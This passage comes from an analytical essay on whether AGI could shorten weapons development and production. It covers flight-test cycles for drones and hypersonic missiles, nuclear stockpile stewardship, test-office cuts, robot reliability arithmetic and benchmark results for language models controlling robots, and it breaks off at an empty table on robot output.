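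This comparison favors the drones because it sets small revisions against an entirely new missile. Combat is also a poor test, since a crew that loses contact with a drone may not know whether jamming, gunfire or a bad solder joint brought it down. Testing in combat still works because crews fly enough drones for patterns to emerge.

An expensive missile gives engineers far fewer chances to learn. Bath counts at least three Russian firings of hypersonic ballistic missiles at Ukraine between November 2024 and July 2026. Engineers could not learn much about a weapon fired so rarely, even with daily feedback from the front. Such feedback can still help with larger machines that armed forces use often. Lavelle gives the example of the P-51 Mustang, a Second World War fighter that got a new engine after pilots complained about its range and its performance at altitude.

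### When simulation replaced the full test

Nuclear warheads seem to show that a country can do without full tests. The United States carried out its last nuclear test on September 23, 1992, its 1,030th by Los Alamos National Laboratory's count. It has since relied on stockpile stewardship, a program that inspects stored warheads, runs experiments short of a nuclear explosion and simulates the rest. The NNSA (2022) reported that the directors of its three laboratories had certified for 25 years that the warheads remained safe and effective without new explosive tests.

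However, the simulations depend on past nuclear tests. Miller (2025), in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing*, explains that scientists check the simulations against the results of those tests and new laboratory experiments. Designers once had to adjust their models to fit individual tests. With computers ten million times more powerful than those of 30 years ago, one model can match a broad category of warheads, although none yet matches the whole test record. Miller considers the approach valid only while changes to a warhead are "well grounded in the past nuclear test data base" and leave enough margin for error.

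George Miller is a former director of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and helped to develop the program, so his assessment of it is not neutral. He has changed his mind, though. In 1992 he told Congress that the country was not ready for much tighter limits on testing. He is now responding to Mark Schneider, who wants the United States to resume nuclear tests and argues that virtually nothing else enters service without a test of the finished product. Miller says that there were never enough nuclear tests to prove a warhead reliable, and that certification always rested on expert judgment.

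Both arguments suggest that AI could not replace the testing of an unfamiliar weapon with simulation. The Pentagon, for example, studied hypersonic flight from the 1950s to the 1980s without producing a usable weapon, and it has few past flights to learn from. A modest change to a well-tested missile is a much better candidate for simulation. Miller also notes that as data and simulations improved, new warhead concepts needed significantly fewer tests, so long as they resembled earlier ones. The first AI-designed weapon of a new type might therefore take years to test, and later weapons of that type much less time.

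### What a government at war could waive

In 1974, Miller took over a group whose design for part of a warhead had not performed as expected. The group developed, built and tested a completely new design in about four months, with no modern AI or robots. Miller credits a willingness to take risks, clear authority and a capable production system, and blames today's long schedules mainly on that system's current weakness. But the group already had a test site and factories, which a country starting a new kind of weapon may lack.

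Many current delays are administrative. Air Force testers told GAO that they had historically waited for a signed final report before sharing their findings. A late federal budget delayed the order for Dark Eagle's third set of launchers by six months. A separate GAO report describes officials who rush to commit money before they lose it to another program and often measure success by how much they have spent. AI could draft a test report in minutes, but a government would have to change the rules and incentives itself.

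In May 2025 the defense secretary ordered staff cuts at the Pentagon's test office, which oversaw 173 programs that year, and in November he ordered the department to reduce test oversight. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the office's remaining staff think the cuts make it more likely that troops will receive weapons with undocumented faults.

Skipping tests can waste more time than it saves. The Army spent seven years developing an augmented-reality headset and made almost 10,000 of them with little evidence from realistic tests. Soldiers found them hard to wear and no better than their existing equipment, and the headsets are now in storage.

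With Dark Eagle, the Army has accepted a different risk by equipping its first unit before the full evaluation. DOT&E's *Long Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* notes that early tests did not use realistic targets, so nobody had directly confirmed how much damage the missile does. Until the Navy finds out, commanders may fire too many missiles at a target or fail to destroy it. A battery has only eight missiles, so either outcome could cancel out much of the benefit of having them early.

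A government can waive a report or review and override another program's claim to a test range, but materials still need the same time in a furnace, and a faulty missile will fail whether or not the rules required a test.

### How close to weeks?

A simple calculation shows how these delays combine. If a weapon needs n rounds of flight tests, one after another, and each round takes b months to build the test missile, w months to wait for a range and a months to analyze the flight and correct the design, the total is

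T = n(b + w + a)

Take five rounds (n = 5), with three months to build each missile, three to wait and two to analyze. These numbers are invented, but they give a total of 40 months, which is in line with a program like Dark Eagle. The possible savings are:

- AI cuts the analysis and redesign to three days, which saves about 9.5 months.
- The government gives the program priority on a range, so the wait falls to two weeks. This saves 12.5 months.
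- Robots halve the time it takes to build each missile, which saves 7.5 months.

Together, these changes cut the total to about ten and a half months. Even without robots, a program could save some of the building time by making spare missiles in advance, but the spares would be of little use if a failure required new hardware.

One round of building, flying and correcting a small drone might take a week, so five rounds would take five weeks. Lavelle's "mere weeks" is therefore realistic for small drones and for many software updates, and Ukraine reached that pace without AGI. A new hypersonic missile would probably need about a year of flight tests, even with AGI, plentiful robots and a government willing to clear the range.

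## What robots can and cannot do now

The estimate for a new hypersonic missile assumed robots that could halve the time it takes to build one. Today's robots probably couldn't. They can pick goods off warehouse shelves with almost no help, but as of early 2026 none had assembled a piece of flat-pack furniture, and building a missile is more like assembling furniture than picking goods.

### Five levels of readiness

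In their February 2026 survey, Rivière and Denain rated 14 tasks. For each task, they looked at the reliability, speed, cost and transfer of the best autonomous robot of any shape.

| Level | What it means | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots can do only fragments of the task | Assembling furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the lab | Robots have some of the skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, cleaning a kitchen, watering plants, taking out trash |
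| Validated in the lab | Robots have most of the skills and are reasonably reliable | Sorting packages, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do real work in a few places | Delivering food, carrying a person through a building |
| Production deployment | Robots do the job commercially and earn their keep | Picking and placing varied items, inspecting things underwater |

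Warehouse picking is the most advanced of the handling tasks. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that its reliability is above 99%, and possibly 99.9%. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that can handle both books and bags of candy, works at close to human speed and calls a person when it gets stuck. But it works in an area closed to people and can barely move from its spot.

Robots are somewhat less advanced at sorting packages on a conveyor belt. A humanoid from the American company Figure sorted them for an hour in an unedited video, with a claimed accuracy of 95%, but at about a quarter of an average worker's speed.

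Cables matter more to an arms factory because missiles and drones contain many of them. One research robot inserted four types of rigid plug without failing, taking 27 seconds for each. The Chinese battery maker CATL claims that humanoid robots can plug flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. In both cases the sockets were easy to reach. Nobody had tried the harder job of routing cables through a cramped PC case.

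Robots have barely begun to assemble furniture. In the closest attempt, a robot at Berkeley held wooden planks in place while a person drove in all the screws, and the last plank had special handles for the robot to grip.

Robots do well where the surroundings are controlled or small errors are harmless. A robot can be ten centimeters off course when crossing a room, but the same error would make it miss a glass it was reaching for. A missile factory is a controlled setting, which helps, but much of the work there requires precision.

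Rivière and Denain mention an argument that better robot hands would change manufacturing less than people expect, because factories have already divided most of their work between specialized machines and people who do the thinking. This argument seems weaker for weapons made in small batches, because conventional machines are poorly suited to making them.

### Why transfer matters more than speed

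Robots typically take three to ten times as long as a person to do a task, but they can make up for much of this by working longer hours. A robot that works at a quarter of human speed for 20 hours a day would still produce almost 90% of a worker's weekly output. If robots worked at a tenth of human speed, a factory with enough money could still replace each worker by buying about three robots, though this would be expensive.

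Money is less help in getting robots to apply what they have learned to new tasks and places. A robot that has learned one task in one place competes with conventional machinery, which is usually faster and more reliable at a single task. Most tasks that justify the effort of training a robot already have such machines. Understanding AI (2026), a newsletter, reports that humanoids therefore go to jobs that vary too much for conventional automation but not too much for current AI.

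A robot made by Galbot takes boxes off shelves in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse. In May 2026 it needed about 40 seconds per box, and Galbot had to train it on every new product. Galbot said the training took five minutes per product, which is tolerable in a warehouse that adds a few products a week but would be less so on a repair job where almost every object is new.

Robots adapt to some changes more easily than others. Pete Florence, who runs the robotics company Generalist, told Understanding AI that moving a robot to a different background is basically a solved problem, at least for Generalist. Florence was less sure that a robot that had learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zipper could do the same with a backpack that has buckles. An arms factory would face that kind of change whenever a new version of a missile had a different connector or latch.

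### Holson's challenge

Videos of robots folding laundry can make robots look more generally capable than they are. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, published in September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson argued that laundry just happens to suit current methods, and he set robot makers 15 other tasks, such as using a key, making a peanut butter sandwich and peeling an orange. Holson had thought home robots were 15 years away, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*.

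The American company Physical Intelligence took three and a half months to demonstrate ten of the tasks. In *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), the company reports an average success rate of 52%. The robot got through 72% of a task on average, including failed attempts. According to Understanding AI, the robot took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all of the ten tasks.

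Physical Intelligence adapted its robot foundation model to each task with teleoperated examples. Most tasks needed less than nine hours of data. Turning a sock inside out took 176 successful examples, or about eight hours. The company also tried a model that understood images and language but had no general robot training, and it failed every task.

If assembling a missile involved 50 such tasks, and each needed nine hours of demonstrations, the total would be 450 hours, a little over a week's work for ten people. An arms manufacturer could easily afford that, so the success rate is the bigger problem. Physical Intelligence had not tried very hard to raise that rate, and says it has other methods for doing so.

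Some of the robot's limits were physical. Its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and couldn't peel an orange without a metal tool. According to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026), a Chinese company's robot peeled one in April 2026 using only its hands, and was 35% faster.

Holson published a harder list of tasks in January 2026. It includes hammering a nail, making a bed, catching an egg without breaking it, and two longer chores, frying an egg and taking out the trash. By September, Understanding AI had found no announced solution to any of them. Figure's robots made beds later that month, judged by Figure's own rules, but that covers at most one task on the list.

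### Unfamiliar homes and single demonstrations

Figure has run the largest test so far of whether robots' skills transfer to new places. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), announced on September 17, 2026, that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put its humanoids to work there without any new training. The robots, which ran Figure's Helix 2.5 model, had to tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels.

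*Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, a report from the Chinese company Tencent, describes the rules of Figure's housework test. There was no partial credit, so the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, for example. A trial also counted as a failure if a person stepped in for safety. Figure compared two models with the same design and the same training on the three chores. One was also trained on Index, Figure's large dataset of human behavior. That model succeeded in 56% of trials and the other in 9%.

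The homes, toys, towels and bedding were all new to the robots, but Figure had trained the model on each of the chores in other places. The trials are therefore good evidence that a robot can do a familiar job in an unfamiliar place, but they don't show that it can do a job it wasn't trained on.

Even so, this could remove much of the work of installing a robot. Figure's previous model needed data from the place where the robot would work. According to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), Helix 2.5 matched that model's success rate in homes it had never seen, with half as much data on the chores.

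In August 2026, two other companies, Generalist AI and Skild AI, each presented a model that attempts a new task after watching a single demonstration, without further training, much as a chatbot can follow an example in a prompt. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports 59% success on ten short, simple tasks, such as twisting the lid off a jar. Five minutes of training data per task raised this to 83%.

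Skild AI's *Introducing S1* describes longer tasks, including one in which a robot potted a plant 11 minutes after the team began recording a video demonstration. On tasks that were not in its training, the model succeeded 66% of the time after watching a video, compared with 9% for a similar model given written instructions. The 66% is an average for single steps, and when the robot failed a step, a person corrected it so that the test could continue. If a task had ten steps and each succeeded 66% of the time, independently of the others, the robot would finish the task unaided less than 2% of the time.

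Chris Paxton argues in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics* (2026) that this kind of learning matters because people who aren't roboticists could teach a robot to solve their own problems. Factory line workers could then prepare robots for a new version of a product. On November 9, NVIDIA presented GR00T 2, a robot model that learns a task from five demonstrations, according to Le Fil Robotique's *NVIDIA GR00T 2 transfère des compétences humaines aux robots* (2026).

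For now, robots are much more reliable when they have more training on the task. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reported in April that Generalist's earlier model, GEN-1, reached 99% on certain tasks with about an hour of robot data for each. The tasks differ, so this is only roughly comparable with 59% from one demonstration and 83% from five minutes of data. But the comparison suggests that a factory could start with a quick demonstration and collect more data afterward.

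### Why 99% may not be enough

Suppose an assembly has n steps, the robot completes each with probability p, and one failure spoils the product. If the failures are independent, the chance of a good product is

P = pⁿ

For 50 steps, this gives:

| Success per step | Success for the whole assembly |
|---|---|
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |
| 99.98% | 99% |

A robot that fails one step in a hundred therefore ruins about two products in five. To get 99% of products right, it can fail only about one step in 5,000. Real failures tend to cluster, for instance when a batch of parts is slightly out of shape, so the share of good products may be higher than the formula suggests. But long tasks still go badly in practice. In a simulated household benchmark described in Robot Learning Collective's *winning behavior 1k challenge*, the best team's software fully completed only 12.4% of the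 tests it hadn't seen.

The formula also shows why a video of a successful run is weak evidence of reliability. Figure showed a humanoid emptying and refilling a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions, but The Decoder's *figure ai shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that the company did not give error rates or the number of attempts. A robot that completed each action 95% of the time would finish all 61 only about once in 23 tries.

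Fortunately, a failed step doesn't have to spoil the product. In one of Figure's home trials, described in 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), the robot missed an object, changed its angle and tried again. Suppose a robot notices a failure with probability d and then manages to fix it with probability r. Its success rate per step becomes

p′ = p + (1 − p)dr

If a robot succeeds on the first try 99% of the time, notices 90% of its failures, and fixes 90% of those it notices, p′ is 99.81%. Its success rate over 50 steps is then 91%, compared with 61% without error correction. If it notices only half of its failures, the 50-step rate is 76%. Improving error detection can therefore raise the success rate as much as improving the robot's hands.

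In this example, the robot would notice a failure it couldn't fix about once in every 22 products, and could then call a person. The failures it doesn't notice are more dangerous, because a missile with a loose connector may look fine until someone fires it. About one product in 20 would contain at least one unnoticed failure, and a factory would have to catch these by inspecting the finished product. Some mistakes, such as a crack in a brittle part, can't be fixed at all, so r will be much lower for some steps than for others.

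Robots that can call for help are useful well before they are fully reliable. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a laundry robot at a commercial cleaner ran on its own 92% of the time. If calls for help never overlapped, one person could look after about 12 such robots.

### From demonstration to deployment

Robots can make up for their slowness with long hours only if they can keep running. The G1, a popular humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, tends to overheat. An industry analyst quoted by Understanding AI says that operators now get five to 15 minutes of work from it before it has to rest for ten. Earlier versions could carry a small box for five minutes and then needed half an hour or more of rest. A robot that works at a quarter of human speed and rests half the time would produce only about half of a worker's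 weekly output, even if it ran day and night. Cheap parts may be partly to blame for the overheating, since Unitree competes on price.

Other faults appear only after months of use. Some of Agility Robotics' humanoids began to fall over whenever they crouched. The company eventually found that a circuit board in the leg bent slightly over thousands of steps, until crouching unplugged a cable. Most humanoids need power to stay upright, so a fault like this can make one fall and injure someone nearby. Agility therefore keeps its robots in enclosures away from workers. Many factories have flat floors, so they could avoid the problem by using wheeled robots or fixed arms.

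The longest factory trial of a humanoid robot was probably Figure's at a BMW plant in South Carolina. According to Sacra's *figure ai*, a profile for investors, the robot loaded more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours over 11 months, or about one part every 50 seconds. The trial is good evidence of endurance, but loading parts is one of the simpler jobs in a car factory.

Installing a robot has also usually cost more than the robot itself. More general models should lower that cost, but when a neural network fails, it can be hard to find out why.

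Rodney Brooks wrote in 2024 that new technology rarely takes less than ten years to get from a laboratory demonstration into a deployed robot. Self-driving cars fit this rule. In 2015, the head of Google's self-driving car project hoped that his 11-year-old son would never need a driver's license. A year later, Ford promised to mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, now runs robotaxis in 11 cities, but nobody can buy a fully self-driving car. The roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins think that robots' handling of objects today feels like self-driving did in 2015.

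Some robots work faster. Rivière and Denain report that robots from DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and that 99% passed the quality check. But towels are very similar to one another, and a badly folded one can be folded again.

Robots will probably take longer to put into use in arms factories than in laundries folding towels, but less time than self-driving cars took, at least for repetitive work on one product. A factory can control the lighting, the position of each part and the path of every robot, whereas a car has to cope with whatever happens on a public road. The factory can also stop the line when something goes wrong, and a government in a hurry can accept more scrap than a carmaker would. These advantages help less with maintenance and repair, where the faults are different every time. Because a dropped part can be far more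 dangerous in a munitions plant than in a laundry, the first robots there would probably work well away from the explosives.

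## Whether more capable AI would solve robotics

A robot may fail at a job because its control software chooses the wrong movement, or the right one too late. It may also fail because of its body, for example because the gripper is too wide, the fingers can't detect that a plug has caught, or a motor overheats. If control is the bottleneck, AGI could improve existing robots with little more than a software update. Better bodies would take longer, because somebody has to build prototypes, test them until they wear out, and set up factories.

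### The case that control is most of the problem

Binder expects AGI to be able to run robots almost as soon as it exists, because an AI that can do all remote work should also be able to operate machines from a distance, as people already do.

Binder doubts that AI will master only programming and paperwork, although AGI could be defined that narrowly. An AI that can do every remote job needs quick reactions, spatial reasoning, a sense of how objects move and the ability to learn on the job. With those skills, it should learn to operate an unfamiliar machine much as people do. People are passable within hours and proficient within months, and even the hardest machines take them at most several thousand hours to master.

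Large models are too slow for delicate work, in which forces change in a fraction of a second. Binder expects small, fast models to handle this work while a large one supervises. Most hand skills are made up of movements lasting a second or two, such as a grasp or a small adjustment, so a fleet of robot arms could practice them an enormous number of times. Skilled trades also depend on know-how that nobody has written down, but so do many office jobs. Once one AI had learned a trade, its owner could copy that AI.

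The earlier breakdown of heavy-industry work suggests how much of it depends on dexterous hands. The table below subdivides the hands-on third and lists what an AGI would need for each kind of work.

| Kind of work | Share of labor | What an AGI would need |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary, or possible remotely | More than half | No body |
| Operating vehicles and machines | 6% | Sensors and a link to the controls |
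| Reading instruments, inspecting | 8% | Fixed sensors, some drones |
| Hands-on factory work | About 16% | Mostly existing arms and grippers |
| Hands-on outdoor work | About 11% | Rugged mobile machines, many not yet designed |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | About 6% | Roughly humanoid bodies |

In a factory, AGI would make robot arms cheaper to install and could correct their occasional mistakes. Much outdoor construction is coarse work with heavy pieces, and machines already supply most of the force.

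Binder concedes that some tasks would be hard to automate. People still assemble almost all wire harnesses, the bundles of cable inside a vehicle or a missile. Machines can cut, strip and tape the wires, but none can route a whole harness. Work done by feel is also hard, such as fastening something inside a cabinet where neither a person nor a camera can see it. Repairs in cramped places on old equipment are hard too. Binder guesses that if industry had to automate everything today, it would fail at a few percent of tasks and could automate a larger share only awkwardly.

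There is little evidence for that guess. Binder did not grade the construction tasks one by one, and recordings of teleoperated robots mostly show light household work, with little use of tools or force. An arms industry may also have more of the difficult tasks than heavy industry does, because it involves so much cabling.

### Hands, touch and motors

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues instead that the robot's body would soon limit what a perfect controller could do. An average man can lift at least 20 kilograms with each hand. The hand of Robonaut 2, a NASA robot, can carry nine kilograms, and the Shadow hand, which its maker calls the most advanced five-fingered robot hand in the world, can carry four. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while one robot hand in the comparison has 17 sensors and another has 94.

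Roboticist Rodney Brooks, who doubts that new hardware can spread quickly, considers touch even more important. He argues that no robot hand has yet shown much general dexterity, and that today's humanoids won't learn it because human dexterity depends on a sense of touch that the robots' makers don't try to reproduce.

Motors are limited too, because they produce little turning force for their weight, react slowly and work badly at small sizes, where most of the power turns into heat. Projects funded by the British research agency ARIA suggest what better bodies would involve. Three are developing artificial skin, including one that uses a material that conducts more electricity the harder it is pressed and another that measures changes in magnetic fields. Other teams are making artificial muscles as alternatives to motors, using braided tubes, fluid-filled pouches or materials that contract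 under a current. Three more are trying to reduce the number of gearboxes a robot needs.

AI could help with all of these, by suggesting materials or working out where to put the sensors. But Inference Magazine argues that the models would still need data from physical experiments, and that simulation is a poor substitute for testing whether an artificial skin survives a month of hard use. As with research, AI could reduce the number of rounds of testing, but each round would still include building the part and wearing it out.

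Binder replies that most work doesn't require hands like ours. People with numb fingertips are clumsy but can still pick up a full glass without spilling it. People who have lost an arm farm, weld and do construction work with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers worked by a cable and provides almost no sense of touch. They manage because they know what they are trying to do and can watch the hook, and an AGI could do the same.

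A factory can also change the job to suit the machine:

- Mount the tool directly on the arm. A robot doesn't have to grip a screwdriver, and industrial arms can carry up to 2,300 kilograms.
- Redesign the part. Pins can guide two pieces into place, and a robot can squeeze out a bead of sealant instead of sticking down a floppy gasket.
- Replace a broken module and repair it on a workbench elsewhere, as airlines and data centers already do.
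- Build in a factory what workers now install on site. Some companies already ship whole electrical rooms, tested and ready to connect.

These changes are easiest in a new plant, because an old munitions factory already has its pipes and machines in place. Redesigning parts is also harder for weapons than for most other products, because the armed forces may want to repeat some tests before they accept even a small change to a missile, such as a connector that a robot can plug in. A weapon designed from the start for robot assembly avoids this retesting, but it has to go through the full qualification of a new weapon.

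The two sides are partly answering different questions. Inference Magazine criticizes forecasts in which robots do everything a person can do, while Binder asks only whether machines could run heavy industry. It is quite possible that robot hands will stay far worse than human hands for years with little effect on production.

For mass production of weapons, the last few percent of tasks matter even less, because people can do them. Binder notes that if automation cut the labor in a construction project to a tenth, the existing workforce could build ten times as much. A self-sustaining arms industry could not rely on people, so reaching that milestone would require automating or designing away even the rarest necessary repair.

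### Language models as robot operators

A reader commenting on the Inference Magazine essay made Binder's point more bluntly. People can learn to use an unfamiliar teleoperated robot in hours, the reader argued, so if AI couldn't do at least as well, there would have been no real intelligence explosion. Researchers have started to test something like this by letting general-purpose language models control robots.

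*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026), a study done for Anthropic, tested 12 models on simulated robots that the models could control in several ways.

| What the language model does | What the models achieved |
|---|---|
| Commands the motors or the arm directly | Some could balance a four-legged robot; with an arm, they completed 0% to 5.5% of kitchen tasks |
| Writes a program that runs the robot | The best kept the four-legged robot balanced for almost two seconds |
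| Trains a new controller by trial and error | Newer models did better, but on simple tasks they usually did worse than with a program |
| Directs a controller that engineers have already trained | Simple navigation, and far more success with the arm |

In the kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, the model received camera images and readings from the gripper's force sensors after each movement. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded 5.5% of the time. No model got a humanoid robot to stand up from the floor in any attempt.

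The researchers then let the models move a cursor over the gripper camera's picture to find out what was at a given point and how far away it was. On a set of ten tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%, preventing a little over a quarter of its failures. The arm was the same, so the robot's body can't have caused those failures. The model had been bad at judging positions from a picture. The remaining failures could be due to either control or the body.

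A controller trained on arm movements helped more. It proposed each movement, and the language model accepted, changed or replaced it. Every language model did much better with the controller than alone, but the controller did better still by itself, because the models kept changing or replacing good movements. On three new tasks that the controller always failed, Mythos Preview succeeded in a significant share of attempts.

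The models were also too slow to control legged robots. A legged robot needs about 83 commands a second to stay upright, and the models could produce only 0.2 to 0.4, even without reasoning first. They would have to become 200 to 400 times faster, which is eight or nine doublings. To get around this, Berman and colleagues paused the simulated legged robots while the model generated commands. A fixed arm can usually wait for its next command because it doesn't fall over.

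### Two months later

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and robotics researchers began testing it within days. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for two-armed robots. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 trials without any extra training for the tasks. The best of the 40 dedicated robot models on the public leaderboard had scored 19.3%, and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 scored 0.9% with the same control software.

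This is strong evidence for Binder's side, because the simulated robots stayed the same and only the language model changed. GPT-6 Astra's advantage over the dedicated models is less clear, because it received a written description of each task that they did not, and its success rate varied widely between tasks. It arranged number tiles to make the largest number 60% of the time, compared with 4.7% for the best dedicated model. It never succeeded in inserting tubes into a rack, which one dedicated model did 59% of the time. Across all precision tasks, it succeeded only 4% of the time.

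Some of that weakness came from the software around the model. In *JustRUA*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) found that the program planning the arm's path occasionally produced a wild swing, and that GPT-6 Astra received no new images until the swing was over. They stopped every motion after about 0.8 seconds to give the model a new image. They also let it keep all its earlier camera images, gave it depth estimates and let it calculate positions in code. On a smaller set of trials covering the same 42 tasks, its score rose from 29.7 to 50.3 out of 100, with partial credit for partly finished tasks. These changes required no new robot or training, though the final version cost at least $12.53 per attempt.

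In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a group calling itself the Joint Research Team let GPT-6 Astra study recorded demonstrations and take up to ten times the usual number of steps. The model reached 81.9% on RoboDojo, but an average attempt took more than three hours. Many of the extra successes came from detecting a mistake and trying again, and mistakes do no damage in a simulation. The gains were smaller on tasks that resembled none of the demonstrations.

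### The same model on real robots

The Joint Research Team also connected GPT-6 Astra to eight real robot setups, from single arms to a humanoid, without demonstrations. The model picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials. It folded cloth with one arm in two of four trials. It failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug, on three robots.

Plug insertion is a good test of whether a robot's control or its body is at fault. A research robot mentioned earlier inserted four types of rigid plug without failing, so a machine can do the job when the socket is easy to reach. Control was probably much of the problem, although some doubt remains because the robots and plugs were different.

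Other trials ended because the hardware overheated. The finger joints of one robot hand stalled under load and reached 62 °C, which ended an attempt. On another robot, an overheated torso ended both attempts to collect flowers. GPT-6 Astra received no feedback on how hard the motors were straining. Even these failures were partly due to software, since a controller with that feedback could have reduced the strain.

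Zhang and colleagues stopped their tests on real robots after GPT-6 Astra repeatedly made unsafe movements and damaged equipment, though it injured nobody. A munitions plant could not allow such trial-and-error learning near explosives.

The results on touch partly support both sides. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on five simulated tasks that depend on contact, such as inserting a plug. The model succeeded 14% of the time with cameras alone and 50% of the time when it also received written force readings from the gripper. Touch therefore matters a great deal, as Brooks says, but the readings gave only forces in three directions, far less information than the 17,000 receptors in a human hand provide. Pictures from the touch sensors raised success only to 30%, so part of the gain from the written readings came from presenting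 the data in a form the model could use.

Hands with fingers are still a weak point. Zhou and colleagues measured 19% success for GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark where a simulated humanoid uses such hands, compared with 60.5% reported for the best dedicated model. Human operators of robot hands improve with practice, but they already have a lifetime of experience using their own hands.

Combining a general model with a dedicated one seems to work best for tasks that use robot hands. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) tested the two kinds of model, separately and together, on ten simulated tasks scored out of 100. GPT-6 Astra scored 16.6 alone, the dedicated model scored 44.2, and the two together scored 61.6, even though GPT-6 Astra supplied or corrected only 12% of the movements. In the Anthropic study two months earlier, which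 used a different benchmark, supervision by a language model had usually made a dedicated controller perform worse. The Galbot result fits the division of labor that Binder expects, in which a fast controller moves the hands and a slower model notices when something has gone wrong.

### Thinking too slowly

GPT-6 Astra did not narrow the speed gap. In one test by the Galbot Team, controlling 30 seconds of walking took 250 calls to the model, averaging about 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours in total. The simulation was again paused during the calls.

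The world around a real robot doesn't pause while the model controlling it thinks. When the Joint Research Team had GPT-6 Astra operate a Unitree G1 humanoid, the model spent about 90% of the time thinking, and one handling task took over an hour. By the same formula used for research speed-ups, if the model thought 100 times faster and the robot moved no faster, the task would go about nine times as fast and take roughly seven minutes.

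A factory may not need to wait for faster models, because a language model can write a robot's program once and the program can then run without the model. Suppose the model spends ten hours developing a program for one step in assembling a missile. If the robot repeats that step 10,000 times, the ten hours average out to 3.6 seconds per repetition. *ACE-CaP-0* (ACE-CaP Team, 2026) presents a system of this kind, in which an AI refines its program on a real robot and can ask for demonstrations or use a simulation. The finished program still uses the robot's cameras and sensors, but it runs without a human or a language model.

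It is less clear how much help such systems need from people. *CaP-X* (2026) compared 12 models that write robot programs and found that they succeeded less often as researchers removed building blocks designed by people. AGI could presumably write its own building blocks. This approach also suits repeated assembly much better than repairs, where each fault may be new and the system has to reason through the job every time.

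### A way around the shortage of robot data

If robots improve only as fast as companies can record demonstrations, AGI might not speed up their progress much at first. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (August 2026) argues that the strongest general models could get around this limit.

Progress in general AI has so far had little direct effect on robot models. Companies build these around small language and vision models that can already understand an instruction and recognize the objects on a table, so a better language model makes little difference to how the robot moves. Lack of computing power isn't the obstacle either, since Epoch AI finds that training the largest models for handling objects typically takes about 1% as much computing power as training leading models in other fields.

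The essay describes two ways around the shortage. General models could control robots themselves, perhaps by calling on faster controllers, or they could change how engineers train robot models, for example by building much more realistic simulations, working out the necessary movements from existing videos or inventing better training methods. If any of these worked well enough, robots could improve suddenly, and a forecast based on the current rate of data collection would predict the improvement too late.

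Within weeks, GPT-6 Astra appeared and direct control looked much more plausible. In *Robot-Use Agents*, MIT's Isola (2026) points out that a general model running in a data center could use any robot with an internet connection, even one with no new sensors or processors. Until now, engineers have had to write separate software for each type of robot. Isola expects AI to spread through existing machines much faster if general models can control them, although dedicated systems still perform better and may be more reliable when safety matters.

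There is less evidence that training robots in AI-built simulations would work. Friction and other contact forces are hard to simulate, so companies still need real-world data for delicate handling. In the essay, ameliakmichael acknowledges that robots may simply need more real data, and notes that coding agents haven't yet dramatically sped up robotics despite being so useful elsewhere. Inference Magazine adds that researchers can test a new language model entirely on a computer, but must also test a new robot model on slow, breakable machines.

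### Findings that would favor each side

The most direct test would be to have skilled people operate today's robots remotely in an arms factory. They could try to route a cable harness, fit a connector they can't see and replace a worn part in a machine tool. If they succeeded reliably, Binder would be right that today's robot bodies are good enough. Failure would be harder to interpret, because a poor video link or awkward controls could make even a capable robot fail.

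Researchers could also repeat the 11 plug trials on the same robots with each new model. If the success rate rose toward the 17 out of 18 achieved in simple handling, control would have been the obstacle. If it stayed near zero until the robots had better touch sensors, that would support Brooks and Inference Magazine.

Simulations can't predict how long a robot hand will last unless someone has already measured how real ones wear out. If AI needed only two or three prototypes to design a strong, sensitive hand that lasted for months of factory work, that would support Binder's view. If AI did all the design work but each new hand still took years of breakages to get right, the limits of robot bodies would delay the automation of some jobs until well after AGI arrives.

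A robot that trained almost entirely in an AI-built simulation and then plugged in real cables on its first day would be convincing evidence for the leapfrogging argument. A general model that plugged in cables using an unfamiliar robot, at working speed and without breaking anything, would be just as convincing. GPT-6 Astra has so far come close only with rigid objects that it could pick up and put down slowly.

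## How fast robots could be produced

If an AI learned to plug in cables at working speed with any suitable robot, its owner could copy the software to a million robots overnight. But someone would have to build those robots first, and companies now make only tens of thousands of humanoids a year.

### Current output

Denain and Rivière estimated how many robots of each type the world made in 2025, and how fast output had been growing since 2022.

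| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
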